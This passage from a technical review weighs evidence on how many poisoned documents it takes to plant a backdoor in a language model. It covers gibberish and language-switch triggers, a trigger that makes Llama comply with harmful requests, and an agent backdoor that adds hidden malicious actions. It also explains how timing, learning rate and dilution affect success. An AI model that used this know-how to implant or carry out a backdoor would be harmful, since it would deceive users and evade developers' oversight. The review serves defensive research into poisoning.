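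Other methods give different estimates of how much a model can memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) quotes an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train instead of the whole model. By all these estimates, capacity is at most a few bits per parameter and grows roughly in proportion to model size.

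A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it could retain the details of only a tiny part of its training data. Morris and colleagues predict that, for a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, tests based on prediction error cannot detect whether the average document was in the training data. Results from OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, are broadly consistent with this prediction.

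A few hundred documents take up very little of a model's capacity. Even if the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were all random, at 17 bits each, they would take up about 7 million bits. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, could hold about 2.2 billion bits. It could store all the poisoned text word for word in 0.3% of its capacity, so a lack of capacity cannot prevent a few hundred documents from implanting a backdoor.

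A model with spare capacity won't necessarily fill it after a few exposures. In the random-sequence experiments, the models trained on even the largest dataset, with eight million sequences, about 250 times, yet one of them stored only a little over half as much from it as from smaller datasets.

### Why a good learner keeps rare examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate learning can require a model to retain information about a document it sees only once, even though the model has little capacity per token.

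Imagine a program that learns to name birds from n labelled photographs. A few species are common and very many are rare, so some species will appear in only one photograph. If such a species makes up about one in n of all birds, the program will probably meet it again, and remembering the label will pay off. If the species is much rarer than that, remembering the label is useless. One photograph is not enough to tell the two cases apart. Long-tailed data contains so many species of the useful kind that the best policy is to memorize every single example, including the useless ones and even some with wrong labels. Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring them:

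error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × number of single examples the program gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 types and n = 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of each type is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and τ is at least 0.47/n. A learner that ignores these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

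Some of the theorem's assumptions fit language models better than others. It assumes that data has a long tail, as word and topic frequencies do. It also assumes that the rest of the data does not reveal the label of a rare example. This is false for most of a rare document, because ordinary English makes most of its words predictable, and only details such as a name or a telephone number would need memorizing. The theorem concerns classification labels rather than whole passages, although Feldman points to later research that extends the argument to entire examples.

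Another assumption is that learning one rare example helps with others of its type. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested this on image datasets. When they removed memorized examples from the training data, accuracy fell, and they found many cases in which one memorized picture helped the model recognize a similar test picture. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first such test on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. The theorem also gives only the error added by ignoring rare examples. A large language model cannot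 fit all of them, and may simply make those extra errors.

Feldman's point that a learner cannot distinguish a rare but useful example from a rare and misleading one also applies to poisoning. In Feldman's model, a learner does not need to memorize an example that contradicts many others, because it can learn the right answer from the others. But a learner that handles genuine rare text well has no basis for discarding a document that contains an unfamiliar trigger. This fits the count view's distinction between false claims and backdoors, although Feldman did not write about either.

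### From a retained passage to a changed behaviour

A model that can recite a passage may not use its content anywhere else, and documents can affect a model widely whether or not it can recite them. In the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, the model's predictions of scientific papers left out of the training data improved by 0.042 per token, almost twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. This is probably because the training data contained about 61 million tokens of other scientific papers. What those papers had in common changed the model more than the particular content of any one of them.

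Poisoned documents are alike by design, so a model that trains on 250 of them may see each text only once but sees the link between trigger and behaviour 250 times. That is a lot of repetition by the standards of research on memorization. Given a prompt of 150 tokens, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo could complete 54% of passages that had 100 copies in its training corpus. The copies of one such passage made up about 0.000006% of the corpus, far less than the 0.00016% that Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up in their largest corpus. A model can therefore learn something that makes up a tiny share of its data, at least when the copies are identical.

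For a backdoor to work, the model has to connect the trigger with the behaviour in contexts that none of the documents contained. The behaviour must also become more probable than whatever the model would otherwise produce. Suppose that gibberish initially has a 0.01% chance of following the trigger, and that the model otherwise produces ordinary text. Training that makes gibberish a hundred times as likely raises that chance to only about 1%, so the output will nearly always look normal. The link could therefore strengthen over many documents before any change was visible in the attack success rate.

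## Evidence that more clean data dilutes rare content

One direct way to test dilution is to plant the same texts in a small corpus and a large one, train the same kind of model on each, and compare how much each retains. *Hubble* reports such a test for memorized text, and the models trained on the larger corpus retained less. The most striking evidence for the share view comes from experiments with large sets of facts.

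### The same texts in a larger corpus

The main *Hubble* experiment compares eight models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, with or without inserted texts. The insertions included biographies, chats, passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, questions from standard tests of ability, and one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that these counts would be accurate.

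Altogether the insertions came to about 80 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Recall rose with the number of copies in both, but on nearly all the tests it rose more slowly in the larger corpus. This was true of book passages, personal information and leaked test questions alike. *Hubble* presents the result as a generalization of an earlier finding by Sebastian Bordt and other colleagues, that leaked test questions help a model less when its corpus is larger. (One of the test sets turned out to be useless for the comparison, because near-copies of its questions had landed in different groups.)

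Some kinds of text needed fewer copies than others. In the smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after four copies, but only began to recite them after 16. After 16 copies of a biography, it could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. Chats were harder still, and after 64 copies the model could match a description of a user to the right one of ten usernames only 34% of the time.

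These results are evidence against the simplest version of the count view, at least for memorized text, because recall fell even though the copies and the model stayed the same. They do not show that recall depends only on share. If it did, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one. *Hubble* shows that recall falls as the corpus grows, but it does not establish that ratio.

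Dilution also left a good deal of the inserted text detectable. The table shows how well a simple test could identify inserted passages from little-read books after the model had trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that the model predicts a random inserted passage better than a random passage left out of training, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
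|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

Each passage is 1,000 characters long, so 64 copies make up only about 0.000003% of this corpus. The larger model still picked out such passages almost perfectly, and it needed only about a quarter as many copies as the smaller model to reach the same score.

### What happens after the last copy

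A larger corpus lowers a text's share, but it also puts more clean text between the copies and after the last one. The timing runs in *Hubble* keep the number of copies and their share of the whole corpus fixed, and change only when the copies appear. Six models with 1 billion parameters were each trained on 100 billion tokens, with all the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training.

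At the end of training, the tests detected no memorization in the model that received all its insertions in the first quarter. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than a model with the insertions spread over the whole run. In versions saved during training, recall of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still being added, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

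The runs had the same count and share of copies, so neither can explain the difference between them. They differed in how much clean text came after the copies, which was up to 75 billion tokens. Documents scattered evenly over a whole run are a different case, because some of them always come near the end.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed the same process one exposure at a time. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models, with 1 or 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented but realistic subjects. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, and some ten times in different wordings. They tracked the probability the models gave to the right answers to 1,800 fill-in questions. A third of these questions repeated a sentence from a passage, a third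 reworded one, and a third required the model to combine several sentences.

Each exposure brought a quick gain followed by a gradual loss. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain was left:

retention = (current log-probability − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak log-probability − log-probability before the first exposure)

If the exposures raise an answer's log-probability from −8 to −6 and it later slips to −7, retention is 50%.

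Models that had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens all gained about the same amount from an exposure to a new fact. This suggests that dilution comes mainly from forgetting between exposures, not from weaker learning at each one. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and 2,000 steps into the experiment the remaining improvement was about the same for both. This matters for poisoned documents, which are usually similar but not identical. Training with larger batches slowed the forgetting.

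The losses followed a power law in the number of training steps, which means that they were fast at first and then slowed down. Forgetting of this kind allows for something in between the count view and the share view. Suppose that the trace of one exposure shrinks as t^(−k) after t more tokens, with k between 0 and 1. If n exposures are spread evenly over a run of T tokens, what remains of them at the end adds up to roughly

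strength ≈ a × n × T^(−k) / (1 − k)

where a sets the size of a single trace. With k at 0, only the count matters. As k approaches 1, the strength comes close to depending on n/T, which is the share. With k at 0.5, a corpus 20 times as large weakens the effect about 4.5 times, whereas the share view predicts 20 times.

Chang and colleagues also consider the point at which retention would reach zero. If a fact's appearances were further apart than that, its gains could never accumulate, and the model would never learn it. Gu and colleagues describe this threshold as a conjecture based on a fitted forgetting curve. The fading that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 1B suggests roughly where it might lie. Their figures of 68%, 39% and 19% fall close to a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the line reaches zero at about 70 billion tokens. A gap of a billion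 tokens between documents would be far below this limit. But this estimate extrapolates well past the last measurement, and the learning rate was falling throughout that experiment, so the threshold in ordinary pretraining could be quite different.

### Rare facts in ordinary corpora

Language models are bad at obscure facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) took questions from several trivia datasets and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as each question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents, and this held for models with up to 176 billion parameters. The paper reported both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude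 to become competitive on questions with few relevant documents.

This is good evidence that rare facts are hard to learn, but weaker evidence that they are hard because of their small share of the corpus rather than the small number of documents that contain them. Within a single corpus, a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share, so both predict the same pattern. Only a comparison between corpora, or an experiment that adds clean data, can separate the two explanations.

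Later research supports the basic finding but complicates the explanation. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same pattern for scholarly references. Chang and colleagues propose that the pattern arises because a model forgets most of what it learned from one mention of a rare fact before it reaches the next. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks every mention of a person or thing in the training data, which gives a more accurate count than searching for strings of text. It finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. Two other possible factors are when a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to the person or thing involved. The first factor fits the results of the timing runs in *Hubble*.

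### A share below which repetition does not help

Gu and colleagues directly varied the proportions of web text and facts. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, software shuffled its sentences and reworded them from templates, so the model had to learn the facts rather than a fixed string. They tested the model by having it complete sentences that name a person and end with, for example, "birthplace is". Random guessing gets 0.44% of the answers right.

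In one experiment, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens of text, 10% to 45% of which was biographies of 320,000 people. The accuracy figures are averages over three runs.

| Share made up by biographies | Approximate exposures to each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
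| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

When the share rose from 20% to 40%, the number of exposures only doubled, but accuracy rose from chance to 40%. Gu and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. The table doesn't separate the effects of count and share, since both rise together. To separate them, the researchers trained a model at a 20% share for 16 times as long. It was exposed to each biography about 3,000 times, more than seven times as often as the model at 40%, but its accuracy was still near zero.

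This result is the hardest to reconcile with the count view. If exposures simply added up, 3,000 should have been more than enough.

Above the threshold, however, training behaved much more as the count view predicts. For shares above 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew linearly with 1 divided by the share, so halving the share roughly doubled the training time and left the number of exposures about the same. Below 40%, the training time grew much faster. At a share of 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted. Neither view may be right in general, since in this experiment the count view was roughly right above the threshold and the other view was roughly right below it.

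How well a model learned a fact depended on that fact's share of the training data, not on the combined share of all the biographies. With biographies at 20% of the data, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. The researchers then discarded 44% of the biographies at random, leaving about 720,000 people, and repeated the rest more often to keep the combined share at 20%. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to 39.8%. When they kept 800,000 people, accuracy was only 1.2%.

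These figures place the threshold quite precisely. At 800,000 people, each biography made up one part in 4 million of the training text, which was too little. At 720,000 it made up one part in 3.6 million, which was enough. The runs with all 1.28 million people agree, since the model failed at a 30% share, or one part in 4.3 million for each biography, and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share, or one part in 3.2 million. (The 250 poisoned documents in the largest corpus of Souly and colleagues made up about one part in 620,000.)

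Gu and colleagues also tried batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. The pattern stayed the same, so they conclude that a fact's frequency per token matters, rather than its frequency per training step. The pattern also persisted at different learning rates, although the lowest one slowed learning.

### How limited capacity creates a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with the knapsack argument and use it to predict how the threshold changes with model size. The derivation has four steps.

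1. A larger model predicts web text better, but with diminishing returns. If M is the model's capacity, its error on web text is about C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants.
2. One more unit of capacity therefore reduces that error by about A × α × M^(−α−1). The larger the model already is, the smaller this gain.
3. A random fact has no diminishing returns. Storing one bit of it saves one bit of error every time the fact comes up, until the model has stored all of it. If the fact comes up with frequency f in the training data, each unit of capacity spent on it reduces the average error by f.
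4. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if f is larger than the gain from spending the same capacity on web text. When web text makes up nearly all of the data, the threshold is

f ≈ A × α / M^(α+1)

All facts with the same frequency cross this threshold together, so accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually. The formula also explains why discarding biographies helped. With fewer people in the set, each remaining fact appeared more often, which moved the whole group above the threshold.

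To test the prediction, the researchers estimated α from the errors of models of different sizes on web text. They got 0.283, so the threshold should be inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.283. They then measured this exponent separately, using 10,000 biographies in 100 groups that differed widely in frequency. For each model size, they found the group at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19 times.

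They found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in the training data. However, the slope differed between families, and page views are a crude measure of what a corpus contains.

The theory describes an ideal model that has trained long enough to use its capacity perfectly, which no real model does. Most of the experiments used very small models. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies respectively. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in real data, where some facts are easier to learn than others and each fact may have its own threshold.

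A bigger problem with applying these results to poisoning is that the biographies contain a huge number of unrelated facts. Learning where one invented person was born doesn't help a model learn where the next was born. Gu and colleagues also tested something closer to a single behaviour. They took a collection of mathematical web pages and added examples of how to find the largest of 30 numbers. Accuracy again jumped when the model or the share of mathematical text became large enough, but the examples took up a much smaller share of the data than the biographies had. When half of the data was mathematical text, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than about 0.01% of its training data. There are 10^60 possible lists of this kind, so the model cannot have memorized the answers.

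A model of the same size learned many biographies only when they filled about a third of its training data, but could learn one general rule from a ten-thousandth of the data. Producing gibberish after a trigger seems more like following a general rule than recalling biographies, so under the knapsack account it should still have a threshold, but probably a low one.

### Damage to general quality

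Poisoned text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder and colleagues measured this as the relative increase in perplexity on clean data:

damage = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model − 1

They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and added different amounts of poison, made up of conversations in which a trigger was followed by gibberish or by French text. Although these are typical documents for a backdoor, the researchers looked only at performance on clean text. They found that the damage was approximately a power of ε, the poisoned share of the training tokens:

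damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results.

Smooth theory predicts that a should be 2, and a model with one parameter is enough to see why. Let d be the parameter's distance from its best value for clean text. Near that value, the error on clean text is shaped like the bottom of a bowl and rises by ½ × h × d², where h describes how steep the bowl is. The poisoned text pulls the parameter to one side with a strength g. For small ε, training on the mixture then minimizes

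½ × h × d² − ε × g × d

The minimum is at d = ε × g / h. Putting this back into the first term gives a rise in clean error of ε² × g² / (2h), so the exponent is 2.

The measured exponents did not follow this pattern. They started near 1 early in training, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. Part of the reason is that training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Away from the minimum, the loss increases in proportion to how far the poison moves the model, which gives an exponent of 1.

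For the later drift in larger models, Halder and colleagues propose that a model learns quickly in some directions and extremely slowly in others. Longer training keeps reaching slower directions, where even a little poison can move the parameters a long way. In their theory, the exponent then approaches

a = 2β / (β + γ)

where β describes how fast the part of the clean signal that the model has not yet learned shrinks during training, and γ how fast the influence of the poison grows. If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3. They prove results of this type for a simplified model with one kind of data, but the step to language models depends on assumptions that they leave for future work to establish.

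Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.01% of the data cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if the exponent a is 2, but only by a factor of 100 if a is 1. Small amounts of bad text therefore do more harm than smooth theory suggests, though diluting them still helps.

As evidence for the share view, these runs have the same weakness as the research on rare facts, because at any given length of training, a model with half the share of poison had also seen half as many poisoned documents. The drift in the exponents shows that share cannot be the only thing that matters, since the same share did different amounts of damage at different points in training. The experiments also used larger shares of poison than most research on backdoors, and Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not extend to arbitrarily small ones. Even if it does, a backdoor could still work when the rise in perplexity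 on clean text is negligible.

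## Evidence that the number of poisoned documents decides

Halder and colleagues measured how poisoned text affects a model's general quality, not how much of it a backdoor needs. The main evidence on that question comes from a study by Souly and colleagues, which Britain's AI Security Institute carried out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and published with them in October 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes it as the largest study of data poisoning to date. How strongly its figure of 250 documents supports the count view depends on what the researchers varied, by how much, and what else changed at the same time.

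### Seventy-two models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on its compute-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They trained each of these configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

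The poisoned documents taught the model the gibberish backdoor. The researchers tested it on the openings of 300 texts that the model had not trained on. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because a rise that large means the text is noticeably degraded.

No run with 100 poisoned documents implanted the behaviour. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts of the compute-optimal runs.

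| Parameters | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents seen when gibberish began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor and acquired it last, even though poisoned documents made up 22 times as large a share of its corpus as of the largest model's. If share decided the outcome, its backdoor should have been the strongest. With 500 poisoned documents, the four models were hard to tell apart. Perplexity climbed steeply in all of them between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, and ended 355 to 460 above normal.

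These results rule out the strict view that a fixed share of the corpus must be poisoned, at least for this backdoor and when models and corpora grow together. The smallest model needed more than 100 poisoned documents. If the number needed grew in proportion to the corpus, the largest model would have needed more than 2,000, but 250 were enough. The smallest model may have needed fewer than 250, but because 100 failed, 250 was at most two and a half times the number it needed.

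### How much growth three counts could hide

The largest model differed from the smallest in both size and data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of clean data. The runs with half and double the usual data test whether clean data dilutes the poison, because they hold the model and the number of poisoned documents fixed. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens. In all three cases 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, and gibberish began after roughly 150 to 250. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with gibberish beginning after 100 to 200. If the number needed grew in proportion to the corpus, it would have risen from more than 100 in the smallest corpus to more than 400 in the largest, and 250 would have failed there.

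This is good evidence against strict dilution, but it covers only a fourfold range of clean data. The choice of counts limits it further. Since the researchers tried 100 and 250 but nothing in between, the true minimum could lie anywhere in that gap, and it could rise across the gap as the corpus grows. Suppose that the number needed follows a power of corpus size:

documents needed = constant × (tokens in the corpus)^b

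Suppose the minimum number of poisoned documents needed is proportional to the corpus size raised to the power b. Then b is 0 if only the number of poisoned documents matters, and 1 if only their share of the corpus matters. If the minimum rose from just over 100 to just under 250 while the corpus quadrupled, b would be log 2.5 / log 4, or 0.66. In the compute-optimal runs the corpus grew almost 22-fold, so the same calculation puts b at 0.30 at most.

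The next table extends these limits to much larger corpora, starting from 250 documents. One column is for a compute-optimal model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The other is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, which is 42 times the compute-optimal amount for a model that size.

| Assumption | Compute-optimal model, 15 trillion tokens | 7-billion-parameter model, 5.93 trillion tokens |
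|---|---|---|
| No growth (count view) | 250 | 250 |
| Fastest growth that the final results allow | about 840 | about 3,000 |
| Proportional growth (share view) | about 14,400 | about 10,600 |

The second column is harder to judge, because Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for Olmo 3. Their experiments provide little evidence about a small model whose poisoned documents are a tiny fraction of an enormous corpus.

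The middle row probably understates the evidence for the count view, because a run with 500 poisoned documents also passes through smaller counts, such as 100, 150 and 200, and the researchers could see when the behaviour appeared. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it appeared after nearly the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus contained 250 or 500, although the runs with 250 had twice as much clean text between poisoned documents. The smallest model may be an exception. It needed about 190 poisoned documents in the 250-document runs, while in the 500-document runs all the models began to change after roughly 100 to 125. With only three seeds per setting, this difference could be noise or a slight effect of dilution.

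*Hubble* found that a model recalled inserted texts less well when its corpus was five times as large. This does not necessarily conflict with these results, because *Hubble* measured recall on a continuous scale, whereas a backdoor counts as a success once it passes a threshold. The link between trigger and gibberish can therefore weaken somewhat and still pass.

### Changing the mixture in a single model

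Pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published saved versions from throughout training, so the researchers could resume from one of these under the original conditions, with batches of 1,024 sequences. They also changed the backdoor so that the trigger would make the model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing coherent text instead of gibberish.

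The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5% in runs of 300 steps that started halfway through Pythia's pretraining. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences switched language about equally often, even though those with a low poisoned share had by then trained on far more clean text.

That is a 50-fold range of shares in one model, much wider than in the pretraining runs. But poisoned sequences were frequent even at a share of 0.1%, which averages one per batch, or one every 2 million tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, poisoned documents were a billion tokens apart. The Pythia runs show that nearby clean text doesn't stop the poison from working, but the model had almost no time to forget it between poisoned sequences.

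The model did need to see more poisoned sequences before it learned the behaviour when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues set this share at 10%, 25% or 50%, and used a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing of the batches hardly mattered. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of poisoned gradient steps, which would explain the effect of the larger share. A thousand poisoned sequences take up about ten steps if they fill a tenth of each batch, but only two if they fill half.

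The researchers also tested whether clean data from earlier in training protects a model. They took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, and trained each on batches of only poisoned documents. All three had high attack success rates after about four batches. Earlier training on clean text therefore seems to offer no protection against this kind of concentrated poisoning. The test did not measure the effect of clean text that comes between poisoned documents or after them. Clean text that came afterwards did slowly weaken the backdoor when the researchers continued training.

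Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, roughly 16 times the 250 documents that were enough in the pretraining runs. The behaviours and models differ, but this fits the idea that the number of poisoned training steps matters as well as the number of documents. The number of poisoned steps needed can't be constant either, because four were enough here, while the pretrained models needed more than 100 documents, nearly all in separate steps. A step on a fully poisoned batch presumably changes a model much more than a step on a large batch with one poisoned document. So the figure of 250 applies to poison spread thinly through a corpus, which is also the most realistic case.

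### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Each training set contained ordinary harmless conversations, harmful requests without the trigger paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger paired with compliant answers. They trained the model on the data once, in batches of 32.

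Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The trained models still refused nearly all harmful requests when the trigger was missing or only a similar phrase was present.

The design limits what this shows about dilution. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so a larger training set contained more harmless conversation but no more refusals. The researchers therefore did not independently vary the number of refusals, the clean data that should matter most under the conditional view.

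They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and they could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish the details of the service. They also taught it the switch to German, using general-knowledge questions and answers. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Each figure comes from few runs, mostly two or three for the smaller sets and often just one for the largest.

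The learning rate had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. In the set of 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. The number needed can therefore differ several-fold between developers with different training settings, even if it is nearly constant across datasets.

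The order of the data mattered too. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. Putting them at the end worked about as well, provided there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate had not fallen close to zero. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

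In one exception, earlier clean data made the model harder to poison, unlike in the Pythia test. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and the model needed more poisoned examples at the end when 10,000 clean examples came first than when only 1,000 did. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

### How slowly the required number grows

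To summarize the fine-tuning results, Souly and colleagues had a program search for simple formulas that fit them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

where n is the total number of training examples and p the number of poisoned ones. Without poison the formula gives a success rate of 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example then shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a success rate s gives

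p = ln(ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)) / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the dataset appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so it has very little effect. The table shows the number of poisoned documents needed for an 80% success rate. The last row goes far beyond anything the researchers tested.

| Training examples | Formula as published | Same formula with 0.94 in place of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 54 |
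| 10,000 | 35 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 63 |
| 10 million | 40 | 68 |

The published formula gives numbers that are clearly too low, since the same paper reports that the attack needed 50 to 90 examples. Rounding could explain the gap, because a constant printed as 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and 0.94 brings the numbers into the reported range. Whatever the constant's exact value, a dataset 100 times as large needs 17% more poisoned examples. The equivalent formula for Llama gives an increase of about 11%, from 30 to 34.

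The formula for Pythia doesn't include the size of the dataset. It gives a success rate of 90% at a count of four, which makes sense only if it counts fully poisoned batches, although the accompanying text describes the count as poisoned samples.

Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the exact form of these equations, because a slightly different selection of data or permitted operations could have produced different ones. Three dataset sizes are too few to distinguish a double logarithm from a slow power law. The reported range is more reliable. At worst, the number needed rose from 50 to 90 while the dataset grew 100-fold, or by about a third for each tenfold increase. This is far less than proportional growth, but the fine-tuning runs were tiny compared with pretraining.

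### Counts in other fine-tuning experiments

Earlier work had already suggested that about a hundred examples can be enough. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned T5 models, an earlier family from Google, on about 5,000 examples of judging whether texts were positive or negative. They tried to make the models judge any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. With 100 poisoned examples that carried wrong labels, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts containing the name, including texts for tasks it had not trained on. When the poisoned examples all had correct labels, the figure was 55.6%, and 400 such examples raised it only to 77.6%.

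These results don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, because the amount of clean data stayed the same and 100 examples were also 2% of the total. They do show that repeated exposure matters. The models went through the data ten times, and after two passes the wrongly labelled examples had a success rate of only 21.4%.

*SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), is closer to a replication of the count result. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Their backdoor makes an agent add a hidden malicious action to its legitimate work when the trigger is present. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

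No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed that mark, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the data, they found no steady trend. Like Souly and colleagues, they conclude that a larger clean dataset offers no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. However, their clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so they could easily have missed a slow rise in the number of poisoned examples needed.

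Their runs also show that the threshold can be sharp and unpredictable. In one setting near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training errors were almost identical. A single run at a given count may therefore put the threshold in the wrong place, and many experiments are too expensive to repeat.

Clean data did affect how often backdoored models misbehaved without the trigger, and such misbehaviour makes a model much easier to catch. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor performed the malicious action in no more than 2% of cases without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%.

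### When clean data strengthens the poison

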